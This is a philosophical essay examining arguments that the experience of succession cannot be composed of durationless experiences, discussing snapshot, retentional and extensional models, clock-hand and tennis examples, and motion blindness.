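# Arguments that experienced succession cannot be assembled from durationless instants

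## What it means to experience one thing after another

Philosophers of temporal experience study how conscious creatures perceive change, movement and succession. Their standard example is a listener who hears someone sing do, re, mi. She normally hears do give way to re, and re to mi, rather than hearing three notes and then working out their order. Extensionalists hold that such an experience must itself take up time, and that no series of instantaneous experiences could amount to it.

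Three facts about this listener are easy to confuse. The notes are successive, because the singer produces do before re. The listener's hearings are successive, because she hears do before she hears re. She also hears the succession itself, in that she hears re as following do.

Two notes can occur one after the other without the experiences of hearing them doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present*, two stimuli of about a millisecond each must be roughly 30 milliseconds apart before people perceive one as following the other, though the threshold varies considerably between the senses. Experiences also differ from their stimuli in when they occur and how long they last. A stimulus takes between 60 and 500 milliseconds to produce an experience, and a one-millisecond flash can produce a visual experience that lasts 100 milliseconds or more.

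Having one experience after another is different from experiencing one thing as coming after another. Christoph Hoerl, in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, illustrates the difference with a clock. We see the second hand moving, but we can only discover that the hour hand has moved. Someone who looks at the hour hand at three and again at four has two successive experiences but doesn't see it move in either. A neurological patient known as L.M. experienced something like this all the time because her motion perception was severely impaired, a condition neurologists associate with damage to a visual area called V5. Tea looked frozen to her as she poured it, and people in a room were suddenly here or there without her having seen them move. Her case makes it hard to deny that most of us have something she lacked, although it doesn't show what perceiving motion consists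 in.

A *succession of experiences* is several experiences occurring one after another, whether or not the person experiences anything as following anything else. An *experience of succession* is an experience in which one thing seems to follow another. The contrast is usually traced to William James, who wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that a succession of feelings is not in itself a feeling of succession. In *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself*, Hoerl counts three quite different arguments under this slogan.

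### The puzzle, and the specious present

Some plausible claims about the present make it hard to explain how we hear re follow do. We remember the past and anticipate the future, but we seem to perceive only what is present. Strictly speaking, the present has no duration, since if it had any, part of it would already be over. Change takes time, so it seems to follow that we never perceive change, although we plainly seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), by the extensionalist Barry Dainton, calls this the paradox of temporal awareness.

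Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, accepted that the senses alone cannot show us succession. He held that they operate only at the present point of time, in which there can be no succession, so we need memory to tell us that a body has moved. He allowed people to speak of seeing things move, as long as nobody took the words strictly.

"We are aware only of the present" can mean that everything we perceive is happening now, or that our perceiving of it happens at a single moment. In *Perceiving Temporal Properties*, Ian Phillips blames the puzzle on an assumption of the second kind, that anyone who experiences succession must experience it at a moment. Philosophers call this the *principle of simultaneous awareness*, and Phillips thinks it is false. James quoted with approval nearly the same claim from the psychologist Volkmann, that to represent A and B as successive,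 one must represent both at once.

James's better-known contribution was to deny that we ever meet the durationless present in experience. He thought it an abstraction that we conclude must exist only by reflection. We actually live in the *specious present*, a short interval whose contents we can experience together as successive. Holly Andersen's *The Development of the 'Specious Present' and James' Views on Temporal Experience* describes the doctrine as the view that we experience the present as having a short but nonzero duration. James compared it to a saddle on which we sit and look both ways into time. He took the term from "E. R. Clay", the pen name of E. Robert Kelly, whose examples were the notes in a bar of a song and the positions of a meteor, all of which seem to belong to the present while they last. Clay called this present "specious" because he thought it was really part of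 the recent past.

In a discussion of Kelly, *The Alternative Father of the Specious Present* gives two reasons for positing a specious present. The first is that a whole interval seems to be present, and the second is that our experience of succession needs an explanation. The extensionalist's argument relies mainly on the second.

Estimates of how long the specious present lasts differ widely. James put its core at a dozen seconds or less, relying on experiments about how many strokes of sound a person could grasp as a group. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel gave two to three seconds. Philosophers who mean only the interval over which we directly perceive change give shorter estimates. Michael Lockwood suggested a second or a second and a half, Dainton half a second or less, and Galen Strawson about 300 milliseconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple test in which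 you clap three times, a second apart, and ask whether you still directly hear the first clap when the third arrives. Most people will probably say no, which is evidence against the longer estimates. If our singer takes half a second over each note, do, re and mi last a second and a half in total, so on most of the shorter estimates the listener never has all three in one specious present. She would hear do giving way to re, and then re giving way to mi.

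### Three models of the listener

On the *snapshot view*, also called the cinematic model, the listener experiences do, then re, then mi, but none of these experiences presents one note as following another. Her conviction that re followed do must therefore have another source, which Reid took to be memory. Philippe Chuard, who defends the view today, also appeals to the gradual transitions between one content and the next, and to our inability to notice small gaps and jumps. On this view, we do not perceive change, but Chuard grants that we seem to and tries to explain why.

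The *retentional model* holds that we really do perceive change. When re sounds, the listener has a momentary or very brief experience that presents re as happening now and do as only just past. When mi sounds, a new experience presents mi as now and re as just past. Edmund Husserl, who worked on this model for much of his career, called this present awareness of the recent past "retention" and insisted that it was not ordinary memory. Some recent defenders explain the idea in terms of representation. They think an experience can present an interval without occupying one, just as the word "red" can stand for a colour without being that colour.

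On the *extensional model*, perceived change is also real, but the experience itself unfolds over time. Hearing do and hearing re are earlier and later parts of a single experience, which lasts roughly as long as the notes seem to. By the time re sounds, the part in which the listener heard do is over, and she needs no present copy of it. But the two parts must belong together in her experience even though they happen at different times. Dainton calls this relation *co-consciousness*.

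Retentional and extensional theorists both accept the specious present and agree that what an experience presents has duration. They disagree about whether the experience itself also has duration, as extensional theorists hold.

### Having no duration, being brief, and being discrete

The word "momentary" can describe both durationless and very brief experiences. A *durationless* experience exists only at an instant, so it has no earlier and later parts. A very brief experience, even one lasting a thousandth of a second, has a first half and a second half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, some snapshot and retentional theorists hold that the experiences in question are strictly durationless, while others allow them a small finite length because neural processes take time. Geoffrey Lee belongs to the second group. His "atomic" experiences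 last a short time but have no briefer experiences as parts, which is why he is not an extensional theorist.

In a *discrete* series, each member has a next member, as 4 comes next after 3 among the whole numbers. In a *dense* series, there is always another member between any two. Fractions are dense, and so are instants on the usual mathematical treatment of time. If t₁ is earlier than t₂, then (t₁ + t₂)/2 falls between them, so no instant has a next instant. Therefore, if each experience in a stream has a next one, and no gaps separate them, each experience must last for some time.

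Both the snapshot and extensional models can treat experience as either discrete or gapless, although diagrams of them can suggest that discreteness separates the two. Hoerl notes that a snapshot theorist could allow gapless transitions between snapshots, and could give each snapshot something like a shutter speed. An extensionalist could hold that extended experiences consist of phases with short spells of unawareness between them. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend a neuroscientific theory of consciousness called integrated information theory, describe the stream of consciousness as a discrete succession of snapshots, but each takes in a hundred milliseconds or so and is therefore not durationless.

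| | Duration | Kind of series |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical instant | None | Dense: no instant has a next one |
| Film frame, at 20 to 30 frames a second | Brief: about 33 to 50 milliseconds | Discrete |
| State held in a clocked computer | One tick of the clock, or longer if the machine pauses | Discrete |

The snapshot view is also called the cinematic view, but the comparison with film helps it less than one might expect. A film's stills are images on a screen, and viewers see motion rather than separate stills. A snapshot theorist has to explain how static experiences could give us the impression of motion, and pointing to static pictures does not explain that.

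Of the three, the computer's state is the furthest from an instant in one respect, because there is no upper limit on how long it can last. In a clocked machine, a regular electrical pulse triggers each change, and the memory holds one configuration between pulses. At a billion pulses a second, each configuration lasts a billionth of a second, which is still more than zero. An engineer could also halt the machine and leave one configuration in place overnight. Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) makes a related point about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models produce text in small units called tokens, each by a separate computation. One could pause the process between two tokens for any length of time without changing the output.

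### Physical basis and computational step

The *physical basis* of an experience is the physical states or processes on which it depends. For our listener, this is presumably activity in her brain. James proposed that each stimulus leaves a trace that fades gradually, so that at any moment the brain contains fading processes alongside fresh ones, and that the amount of overlap determines how much time we feel has passed. He did not claim to know why such overlap should produce a feeling of duration. On his proposal, an experience that presents several seconds depends on something present in the brain at every moment, so the experience and its basis need not have the same temporal structure.

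Computational functionalists think that consciousness depends on having the right computational organisation. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Andres Campero, Derek Shiller and colleagues (2025) survey objections to that view and to the possibility of conscious digital machines.

A *computational state* is the total configuration that counts as one value in a computation, and a *step* is the change from one such state to the next. A machine that adds 2, 3 and 4 and stores only a running total passes through the states 0, 2, 5 and 9 in three steps. While its circuits switch from 2 to 5, voltages pass through intermediate levels, but none of those levels counts as a state of the computation. As Campero and colleagues note, theorists usually define algorithms purely by their transitions between states. The definition leaves out how long a state lasts, so a fast chip and a clerk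 with a pencil can carry out the same algorithm.

Some writers see an important contrast here between brains and algorithms. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* claims that neural activity is anchored in continuous time in a way that algorithms, by design, are not. It also observes that experience flows and does not stutter from one state to another. One could accept both points and still ask how the claim about physical processes bears on the claim about what experience is like.

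### The argument

The extensionalist's case against durationless experiences goes as follows.

1. A succession of experiences is not, as such, an experience of succession.
2. A durationless experience presents no succession.
3. Putting durationless experiences in order adds nothing that would supply an experience of succession.
4. So experiences of succession are not assembled from durationless ones.

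Premise (1) is weaker than it may look. It is only the claim that being a series is not enough, so a series with the right members, or the right relations between them, might still be enough. Premise (2) is meant to rule out the first possibility, and premise (3) the second. A retentional theorist who believes in durationless experiences will reject (2), since on that view an experience at an instant can present *do* as just past and *re* as now.

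Snapshot theorists can accept every line of the argument, because they do not believe that we have any experiences of succession to assemble. To use the argument against them, an extensionalist must add that we do have such experiences, and Chuard will reply that we only seem to. As it stands, (2) also does not apply to Lee's atomic experiences, because it covers only durationless experiences and Lee's last for a short time. An extensionalist who wants to rule them out needs a different premise.

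All four lines are about experiences, not their physical basis. What premise would have to be added for the argument to count against a mind whose physical basis is a sequence of discrete computational states, and is that premise credible?

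## Why a series of experiences need not be an experience of a series

The argument's first premise is that a succession of experiences is not, as such, an experience of succession. James's version, the best known, is that "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession". Hoerl (2013), in *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself, is Not a Feeling of Succession*, lists it with seven others. Johann Friedrich Herbart, a German philosopher and psychologist, wrote in 1834 that the succession in representation is not a represented succession. Husserl denied that the succession of sensations is the same as the sensation of succession. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars contrasted the perception of a sequence with a "mere" sequence of perceptions. Izchak Miller, in a book on Husserl, held that no succession of awarenesses can "by itself" account for an awareness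 of succession.

Some of these writers seem to regard the point as obvious, but Hoerl finds it surprisingly hard to say what the point is. James, Sellars and Miller qualify their claims with "in and of itself", "mere" and "by itself", while the sentences from Herbart and Husserl contain no such phrase. Hoerl thinks the difference matters, because the slogan has two readings. On the qualified reading, not every succession of experiences is an experience of succession. On the unqualified reading, an experience of succession never consists in a succession of experiences. The unqualified claim doesn't follow from the qualified one, since a wall can consist of bricks even though not every heap of bricks is a wall.

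Extensionalists can accept only the qualified reading. On their model, the listener's experience of do giving way to re consists in a succession of experiences, although many other successions of experiences are not experiences of succession. Hoerl contrasts this with what he calls intentionalism, a family of views whose main example is Husserl's retentional model. Intentionalists accept the unqualified reading as well. For them, one experience replaces another as the melody goes on, and they must explain the heard succession by what a single experience presents. Tye, who holds such a view, accuses extensionalists of confusing an experience with its content.

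The two readings are easy to confuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller moved directly from his qualified slogan to the principle of simultaneous awareness. The principle follows from the slogan only if whatever a mere succession lacks must be present all at once. An extensionalist will say that the succession lacks the right relation between something earlier and something later.

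Premise (1) needs only the qualified reading, which a single example can establish. It would be more useful to know why some successions of experiences amount to experiences of succession and others don't. The three arguments Hoerl finds behind the slogan bear on this question. They concern how we count experiences, what unifies them, and how earlier ones affect later ones.

### The hands of a clock

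The philosopher C. D. Broad drew the contrast between a clock's second hand and its hour hand in *Scientific Thought* (1923). He thought we could not describe the experience of seeing something move to a person who had never had it, just as we could not describe red to a person born blind. Hoerl develops Broad's remarks into an argument he calls the *individuation argument* because it depends on where one experience stops and the next begins.

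The argument is that if we learned of the second hand's movement by comparing where it is with where we remember it being, as we do with the hour hand, watching one would be like watching the other. It isn't, so we must see the second hand moving. But the hour hand is also moving the whole time we look at it. Hoerl's explanation for why we can't see it move is that a single experience can span only a limited interval, and he calls the longest such interval the "specious present". The second hand passes through several distinguishable positions within that interval, while the hour hand barely moves. Someone who stares at the hour hand for an hour has a long series of experiences, none of which reveals any movement.

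A clock's second hand turns 6 degrees a second. Its hour hand takes 43,200 seconds to go round, so it turns 1/120 of a degree a second. Suppose that the specious present lasts half a second, and that on a clock of normal size we can't distinguish positions unless they are more than 1/6 of a degree apart. The figure of 1/6 comes from *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (Fara 2001), which uses it only as an illustration. At the tip of a ten-centimetre hand, 1/6 of a degree is about 0.3 millimetres.

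| Hand | Speed (degrees per second) | Turn in half a second | Time taken to turn 1/6 of a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 6 | 3 degrees | 1/36 of a second |
| Minute | 1/10 | 1/20 of a degree | 1⅔ seconds |
| Hour | 1/120 | 1/240 of a degree | 20 seconds |

We can see a hand moving only if it turns by more than 1/6 of a degree within one specious present. On these figures, the second hand easily exceeds the threshold, while the minute and hour hands fall below it. A hand that went round once every 18 minutes would be right at the threshold. In *Indiscriminability and Experience of Change*, Phillips imagines the specious present changing length while our powers of discrimination stay the same. Watching the second hand would be like watching the hour hand now if the specious present became short enough, and we would see the minute hand move if it became long enough.

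Hoerl uses the argument to criticise common ways of measuring the specious present. Psychologists have studied how listeners group identical sounds, and how often an ambiguous drawing of a cube seems to flip. Hoerl objects that nobody has explained how these measurements bear on our ability to perceive change, which is what the specious present is supposed to account for. He would instead look for the slowest movement that people can see. That speed would give us the length of the specious present only if we also knew the smallest displacement people can detect, and he points out that the smallest detectable displacement may depend on the time between the two positions.

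The individuation argument establishes premise (1) on the qualified reading, because someone watching an hour hand has a succession of experiences without experiencing any succession. It doesn't favour either retentionalism or extensionalism, the two models that take perceived change to be real. A retentional theorist can say that an experience spans half a second because it presents half a second, and an extensionalist can say that it spans half a second because it lasts that long. Both make the same predictions about the clock.

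The snapshot view has more trouble explaining why we seem to see the second hand move but only know that the hour hand has moved. Reid thought that memory tells us of all movement, including the hour hand's, so memory alone can't explain the difference. A snapshot theorist could reply that our memory of the second hand's last position is much fresher, but would still need to explain why a fresher memory should give us the impression of seeing movement.

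Some philosophers reject Hoerl's way of counting experiences. Tye thinks that introspection reveals no boundaries between our experiences, and he concludes that we have one experience from waking up until we fall into dreamless sleep. Several of his critics reply that there are many legitimate ways of counting and no uniquely right one. Hoerl answers both Tye and these critics with one of Tye's examples, in which a listener hears re as she falls asleep and mi as she wakes. Tye counts two experiences because she remembers re without experiencing its transition to mi. But someone awake and watching an hour hand also remembers its earlier position without experiencing the transition to its current one. If the missing transition is a reason to count two experiences for the listener, it is also a reason to count two for the person watching the clock.

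*The Paradox of Temporal Consciousness* (2018), a master's dissertation from the University of Edinburgh, raises a different doubt. In its example, you hear a beep, then another twenty days later, then another after ten days, with each gap half as long as the last, until the beeps fuse. On Hoerl's account, you should at some point begin to hear the succession, which until then you could only remember. If an hour hand gradually sped up, you might well exclaim that you could finally see it moving, but the dissertation claims that there would be no such moment with the beeps, which would only seem to come faster.

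This example is less troubling than it looks, because the listener has hardly any time to notice that something has changed. If we ignore the length of the beeps, the gap doesn't fall below one second until the twenty-first halving, and all the gaps from then on add up to less than two seconds. A fairer example would compare two steady series, one with a beep every ten seconds and another with five beeps a second. Most of us would probably say that we directly hear one beep following another only in the faster series.

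### Why the second hand never looks still

Fara objects to the idea that the hour hand looks still because its changes of position are too small to see. The idea matters to a debate about whether "looks the same as" is transitive (whether A must look the same as C if A looks the same as B and B looks the same as C). Michael Dummett had described watching an object that moves very slowly. After three seconds it still looks to be where it started, and after four it doesn't, although it doesn't look to have moved between the third second and the fourth. Dummett and others took cases like this to show that looking the same isn't transitive, but Fara thinks it is.

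She objects that the explanation would rule out too much. An hour hand turns 1/6 of a degree in twenty seconds. If it looks still for those twenty seconds because we can't see so small a change, then the second hand should look still for 1/36 of a second, the time it takes to turn 1/6 of a degree. A smaller threshold wouldn't help, because any movement divides into parts smaller than the threshold. But a second hand that sweeps smoothly never looks still, however short the period we consider.

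Fara suggests instead that we do perceive the tiniest changes but don't notice them, because noticing a change requires believing that there is one. She compares this to a friend's lightened hair, which we may see without noticing until someone points it out. Phillips objects that pointing out an hour hand's movement over a few seconds doesn't help us to see it. Phillips also objects that Fara's reasoning would apply to any threshold, so it implies that we perceive changes of any size. Phillips thinks this is plainly wrong, since microscopes do more than help us to notice what we could already see.

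His own reply begins with the specious present, which Fara's argument leaves out. Whether we see a hand moving depends on how far it moves during the interval that one experience spans. In half a second, the second hand turns through 3 degrees, eighteen times the threshold of 1/6 of a degree. The hour hand takes twenty seconds to reach that threshold, and no single experience spans twenty seconds.

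That explains why we see the second hand move, but not why it looks to be moving *all the time*. Phillips accepts the philosopher Benj Hellie's distinction between failing to see something change position and seeing it stay where it is. He thinks this may explain why the hand doesn't look still during 1/36 of a second, but not how it can look to be moving then.

Phillips traces the puzzle to what he calls the *zoëtrope conception*. A zoëtrope is a drum with a strip of still pictures inside, and anyone who looks through its slit as it spins has the impression of a moving figure. On the zoëtrope conception, experience likewise consists of very short, independent experiences, each of a static scene, so at every moment the hand must look to be in some particular place. If it looks to be in the same place at the start and end of 1/36 of a second, it seems that it must look still in between.

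Phillips replaces this conception with two claims. The first is that what we experience over a very short time depends on what we experience over a longer time that includes it. Throughout the half-second, the viewer is seeing the hand travel between two positions she can tell apart, so at every point within the half-second she is seeing it on its way from one to the other. Similarly, a couple are dancing during any nanosecond of a waltz, although it sounds absurd to suppose that someone danced for a nanosecond.

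The second claim is that over very short times the viewer sees that the hand is moving without seeing precisely how. Phillips calls such content "determinable". He compares it to looking at a postage stamp without one's glasses and seeing that it is squarish but not that its edge is serrated. Over a hundredth of a second, the viewer can't tell whether the hand sped up, slowed down or made a tiny jump. He therefore distinguishes constant motion from continuous motion. The hand looks to be moving throughout, but the viewer doesn't see it pass through every part of its path, which would require unlimited powers of discrimination.

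This reply removes Fara's objection and saves the individuation argument. Phillips assumes the extensional model, but he says that a retentional theorist can accept the core of his account by applying it to the contents of experience, so the reply doesn't favour extensionalism. It does count against building experiences of motion from independent static ones, if we accept that the second hand really does look to be moving at every moment. Chuard could again respond that it only seems to us that we have such an experience.

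### What unifies the hearing of do with the hearing of re

Other writers think that an experience of succession has a unity that a mere succession of experiences lacks. Hoerl calls this the *unity argument*. His main example, which comes from Tye, goes roughly as follows.

1. When someone hears re following do, her hearing of do and her hearing of re are unified.
2. If that unity were a relation between two experiences, a further experience would have to unify them.
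3. No further experience could do this.
4. So she has a single experience, which presents do and re in different ways.

James accepted something like the second step of the argument. He thought that we feel succession when our successive feelings come with an additional feeling of their succession. Tye objects that this leads to a regress, since the additional feeling would also have to be unified with the others, and that we find no such feeling when we introspect. The argument's conclusion supports the retentional model.

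Hoerl replies that an extensionalist has no reason to accept step 2. On the extensional model, hearing do and hearing re are unified because they are parts of one experience that lasts long enough to include both. Nothing further has to join them, just as nothing further has to join the two halves of a football match. Tye's premise seems compelling only to someone who already holds a non-extensionalist view of experience. If extensionalism is right, step 4 is partly right too, because the listener has a single experience, though one with successive parts.

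Tye also complains that philosophers who posit a relation of unity, as Dainton does with co-consciousness, can say only that it bundles experiences together. Hoerl partly agrees. He thinks phenomenal unity adds nothing to Tye's or Dainton's theory of how we perceive change, because both already hold that the listener has one experience in which both notes figure. But he thinks the complaint owes some of its force to confusing two questions, how a single experience can include both do and re, and what holds our stream of consciousness together over a whole day, including the hours in which we watched a clock without seeing its hour hand move. A substantive relation between experiences may help answer the question about the stream, but Hoerl denies that it could explain how we see the clock's second hand moving.

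One can still ask why hearing do and hearing re add up to one experience in an ordinary listener rather than two. Hoerl answers that the notes fall within a single specious present. He argues that she would hear do, re and mi in isolation only if her specious present were shorter, or if she had three experiences that each lasted a full specious present and contained one note and otherwise silence. With a specious present of one second, those three experiences would take three seconds, much longer than any single experience of hers can last, so they are not the experiences that make up her hearing of a quick do-re-mi.

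This answers the charge that extensionalists can't distinguish the two kinds of case, but it less clearly explains the difference. On Hoerl's own definition, saying that the notes fall within one specious present means that they fall within an interval that one experience can span. This doesn't tell a critic what enables an experience to span that interval. Hoerl would probably reply that the demand for such an explanation is misplaced. He cites James Van Cleve's suggestion that what we must add to a mere succession may be the experience of succession itself, rather than a further ingredient of it.

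*The Paradox of Temporal Consciousness* raises the worry that two sounds can fall within one specious present without our experiencing their succession. The word "sentences", for example, takes less than a second to pronounce and contains the letter *e* three times. We hear the whole word, but we don't usually hear one *e* following another. We may do so if we listen to a poem for its vowels. The dissertation concludes that experiencing succession depends on attention as well as on how close together the sounds are. An extensionalist could reply that we always experience the succession but only sometimes notice it. Phillips's criticism of Fara gives no reason to reject this reply, because someone can point out what we missed, as with the friend's hair.

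### Five spectators at a tennis match

An example from Dainton, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, seems to show directly how much a mere succession of experiences lacks. Five people stand in a line beside a tennis court with their eyes closed, and each in turn opens their eyes for a moment. The result is a succession of five experiences, each of which reveals the game at one moment. But nobody sees the ball move, and nothing here resembles an experience of succession. Dainton thinks that the snapshot view breaks up each person's consciousness in much the same way, and is therefore deeply implausible as an account of what our experience is like.

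The example supports premise (1), and it shows that an experience of succession requires more than a series of experiences in the right order. But unlike ours, these experiences are momentary and belong to different people. To find out which difference matters, we can change one and leave the other as it is.

Suppose first that each spectator looks for a full second. Each now sees the ball move, so the problem is no longer that the glimpses are momentary. Yet there is still no experience of the whole five seconds of play, or of the ball's movement from one spectator's turn into the next. Dividing the experiences among different people is enough to rule this out, however long each experience lasts.

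If one spectator instead opens her eyes briefly five times in quick succession, she might see the ball move, much as cinema audiences see smooth movement when a projector shows them still pictures fast enough. The comparison with film shows that we can't assume that what holds for five people also holds for one, though it doesn't vindicate the snapshot view.

The example therefore counts against the snapshot view only if successive snapshots in one person are as isolated from each other as experiences in different people. Snapshot theorists deny that they are. Chuard's explanation of how things seem to us includes memories of earlier experiences, and the second spectator has no memory of what the first one saw. Dainton's best reply is that memories are much less detailed and vivid than perceptions, so adding them to snapshots would give us something unlike the movement we seem to see. That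 may be right, but it is a separate argument that would also apply to a single person with her eyes open. The example alone shows that experiences in different people are not unified in the way that one person's are, but not that one person's momentary experiences couldn't be.

### Causes, and a patient who could not see movement

The third argument in Hoerl's survey is the causal argument. Suppose that hearing *do* made no difference to anything the listener experienced afterwards. She would then hear *re* just as she would have if *do* had never sounded, so it seems she couldn't hear it as following *do*. An experience of succession must therefore involve earlier experience causally influencing later experience. Those who use this argument to support the retentional model add that the influence must give her experience when *re* sounds some feature it would otherwise have lacked, such as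 presenting *do* as just past.

Hoerl accepts that some causal connection is necessary but not that it has to take this form. The argument relies on a contrast between a listener who hears re following do and one who hears both notes but not their succession. The contrast shows only that something has gone wrong in the second listener, not what. On the individuation argument, she fails to hear the succession because no single experience of hers includes both notes. The relevant causes could then be whatever determines how long a period one experience can span. In the ordinary listener, hearing re is a further part of the experience that began with do, whereas in the other listener a new experience has begun by the time re sounds. Retentional theorists can also describe the case in their own terms, so the causal argument gives neither side an advantage.

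Our ability to perceive change is contingent, and some philosophers think that patients like L.M. have actually lost it. L.M. had *akinetopsia*, or motion blindness, and saw tea as frozen while she poured it. She evidently still had one visual experience after another, and from them she could find out that people had moved about the room. Her case is therefore another example of a succession of experiences without an experience of succession, at least for visible movement.

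The snapshot view need not imply that everyone's experience is like L.M.'s, so the clear difference between hers and ours does not show that the view is false. Chuard's explanation of how things seem to us relies on gradual transitions and on gaps too small to detect. L.M. found that people were suddenly in a new place, which suggests large jumps that she could easily detect. Chuard can therefore agree that her experience was unlike ours.

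Extensionalists could adopt Hoerl's suggestion that a shrunken specious present explains such cases. An examiner could test this, because a shrinking specious present would make slow movements imperceptible before fast ones, since a fast object covers more ground in the time that remains. On the figures used for the clock, a specious present of a twentieth of a second would still be long enough for us to see the second hand moving, since it would turn 3/10 of a degree. The suggestion would have difficulty explaining a patient who could see slow movements but not fast ones. A shrunken specious present should also affect the perception of other visible changes, such as one colour gradually turning into another.

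An alternative explanation of motion blindness does not involve a change in the length of the specious present. Phillips mentions evidence that the visual system can respond to motion itself, not only to changes in position. Damage to that response might remove movement from what a patient sees while leaving her other experiences of change intact. In *Explaining Temporal Qualia*, Farr (2019) describes people with motion blindness as lacking certain motion qualia, the felt qualities involved in perceiving motion. He takes the condition to support his view that what we call temporal experience is a cluster of loosely related responses to change and motion rather than one unified thing.

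If that is what happened to L.M., all three models can accommodate her case. An extensionalist can say that her visual experiences still lasted as long as anyone's but no longer had motion in them. A retentional theorist can say that they still presented an interval, but no movement in it. A snapshot theorist can say that she had lost whatever normally makes a series of static experiences seem like an experience of motion. To decide between the models, we would need to know how her experiences were structured in time, which we can't infer from her loss of motion perception.

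## Whether an experience with no duration could present change

Premise (2) of the argument is that a durationless experience presents no succession. Its classic defence is Reid's argument, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), that we know of motion only with the help of memory. He reasons that the senses and consciousness are both confined to a point of time, which contains no succession, so strictly speaking we can neither sense succession nor be conscious of it.

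Reid draws a conclusion about what we perceive from assumptions about when perceiving happens. If the listener's experience exists only at a point of time, no succession takes place within it. We can conclude that it presents no succession only if we also assume that an experience without duration cannot present anything that has duration. This assumption is easy to miss because the usual phrases are ambiguous. *The puzzle of temporal experience*, for example, describes retention theorists as holding that our experience is fundamentally a presentation of the world at a time. That could mean that the presenting happens at one time, or that it presents the world as it is at one time. Reid needs both claims, and the first does not imply the second.

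Reid's view of memory makes it hard for him to accept, as a general truth about the mind, that a momentary act can present only what exists at that moment. He held that every kind of thought is momentary, and also that memory gives us immediate knowledge of things past. If a momentary memory can be of something earlier, we need a reason why a momentary perception can't be. Reid's reason was that the senses inform us only of what exists at the present moment. But anyone who thinks that we hear do giving way to re already thinks that we can hear what is slightly past, so Reid is assuming what they deny.

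Ying's *Indirect Retentionalism* sets out three principles from Lee about how experiences might mirror events. *Metrical* mirroring requires our experiences to match events in both order and duration, while under *topological* mirroring they need only match in order. *Structural* mirroring requires only that different stages of what we experience correspond to different stages of the experience. Metrical mirroring implies topological mirroring, which implies structural mirroring.

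Structural mirroring is enough to support premise (2), because a durationless experience has no stages and so can't have one for do and another for re. If the stages must also be experiences themselves, the principle rules out Lee's atomic experiences too, which premise (2) does not cover. But retentional theorists reject even structural mirroring.

### Contents and their vehicles

Many recent retentional theorists, including Tye and Grush, are *representationalists* about perception. They think what an experience is like depends on how it represents the world. Philosophers call whatever does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it represents the *content*. The two usually have different properties. For example, the word "red" need not be printed in red, and a newspaper story about a ten-year war doesn't take ten years to read.

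On this view, a perceptual experience can be accurate or inaccurate. The listener's experience is accurate if do sounded and re came after it. This condition depends on the two notes and their order, not on the length of the experience, so a durationless experience could have the same accuracy condition as a long one. Tye adds, from introspection, that when he sees a red flash followed by a green one, he experiences the flashes as successive. He denies that he experiences his *experiences* as successive, just as he does not experience his experience of the red flash as red.

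Grush describes how a brain might produce such contents. His *trajectory estimation model* borrows from control theory, in which engineers design systems that estimate something's state from incoming signals. In Grush's model, the brain estimates at each moment how a state changes over a short interval, and later signals can alter its estimate of an earlier part of that interval.

Grush applies the model to an illusion called the cutaneous rabbit. Experimenters delivered five very brief taps to a person's wrist, five to a place between the wrist and elbow, and five to the elbow. People felt evenly spaced taps running up the arm. The puzzle is how the second tap could feel displaced from the wrist when no tap has yet come further up. Grush answers that the person does feel it at the wrist, but a slightly later experience presents it as having been further along, and people remember only this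 later experience. Dainton replies that the brain may process the whole series before it produces any experience of it. If so, the illusion doesn't show that later experiences present earlier taps again.

If the representationalists are right, premise (2) is false of retentional states, and the argument applies only to static snapshots. It would then achieve very little, because snapshot theorists already agree that static experiences present no succession.

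Phillips objects that time is a special case. We have no reason to think that an experience of red is red, but "our experience is not just of time, but also manifestly in time". The comparison with the word "red" does fail in this respect, but retentional theorists agree that experiences occur in time. To exclude their view, Phillips needs the further claim that the temporal structure of our experience matches that of what we seem to perceive. He accepts this claim, but it is stronger than structural mirroring, so those who reject structural mirroring won't accept it without a separate argument.

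A more serious difficulty for representationalists is that representing a succession is not the same as experiencing one. Someone who reads the words "do, then re" represents the succession without hearing anything. Representationalists therefore need to explain what makes a momentary representation of two notes a case of hearing them.

### A chord or a memory

Suppose that when re sounds, the listener has a momentary experience that includes both do and re. If both notes seem equally present, it's hard to see why she doesn't hear a chord. If do seems past, it's hard to see how hearing it differs from remembering it. Retentional theorists have defended both views. Ying calls those who think all the contents seem equally present *non-modal* retentionalists, and those who think the retained contents seem past *modal* retentionalists.

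A non-modal retentionalist can answer the objection about the chord by distinguishing having two representations at once from representing two things as simultaneous. A musical score shows do and re on the page at the same time, but it represents them as successive when they are written side by side and as a chord when one is written above the other. Similarly, an experience might present do as *before* re without presenting do as past. Lee seems to hold a view of this kind, since he thinks that everything in an atomic experience is fully perceptual and nothing in it is like a memory.

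This shows that the view is coherent, but the score works only because musicians have learned to read it from left to right, and nobody inside the listener reads her experience that way. A retentional theorist still has to explain what makes an arrangement of simultaneous contents an experience of one coming before another.

The objection about memory appeals to how change seems when we perceive it. Foster, an extensionalist, observed that change through time seems as immediate to us as variations of colour across space. Husserl, who distinguished retention from ordinary memory, also denied that retention consists in having an image of the past. Dainton complains that Husserl simply stipulates that retentions have the features his theory requires. Dan Zahavi, a philosopher sympathetic to Husserl, replies that Dainton himself treats co-consciousness as basic and unanalysable, so he can hardly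 object when Husserl does the same with retention.

Zahavi's reply doesn't make retention any less mysterious. But a defender of premise (2) needs to show that no durationless experience could present the note do as just past. The complaint about stipulation shows at most that nobody has explained how a durationless experience does this.

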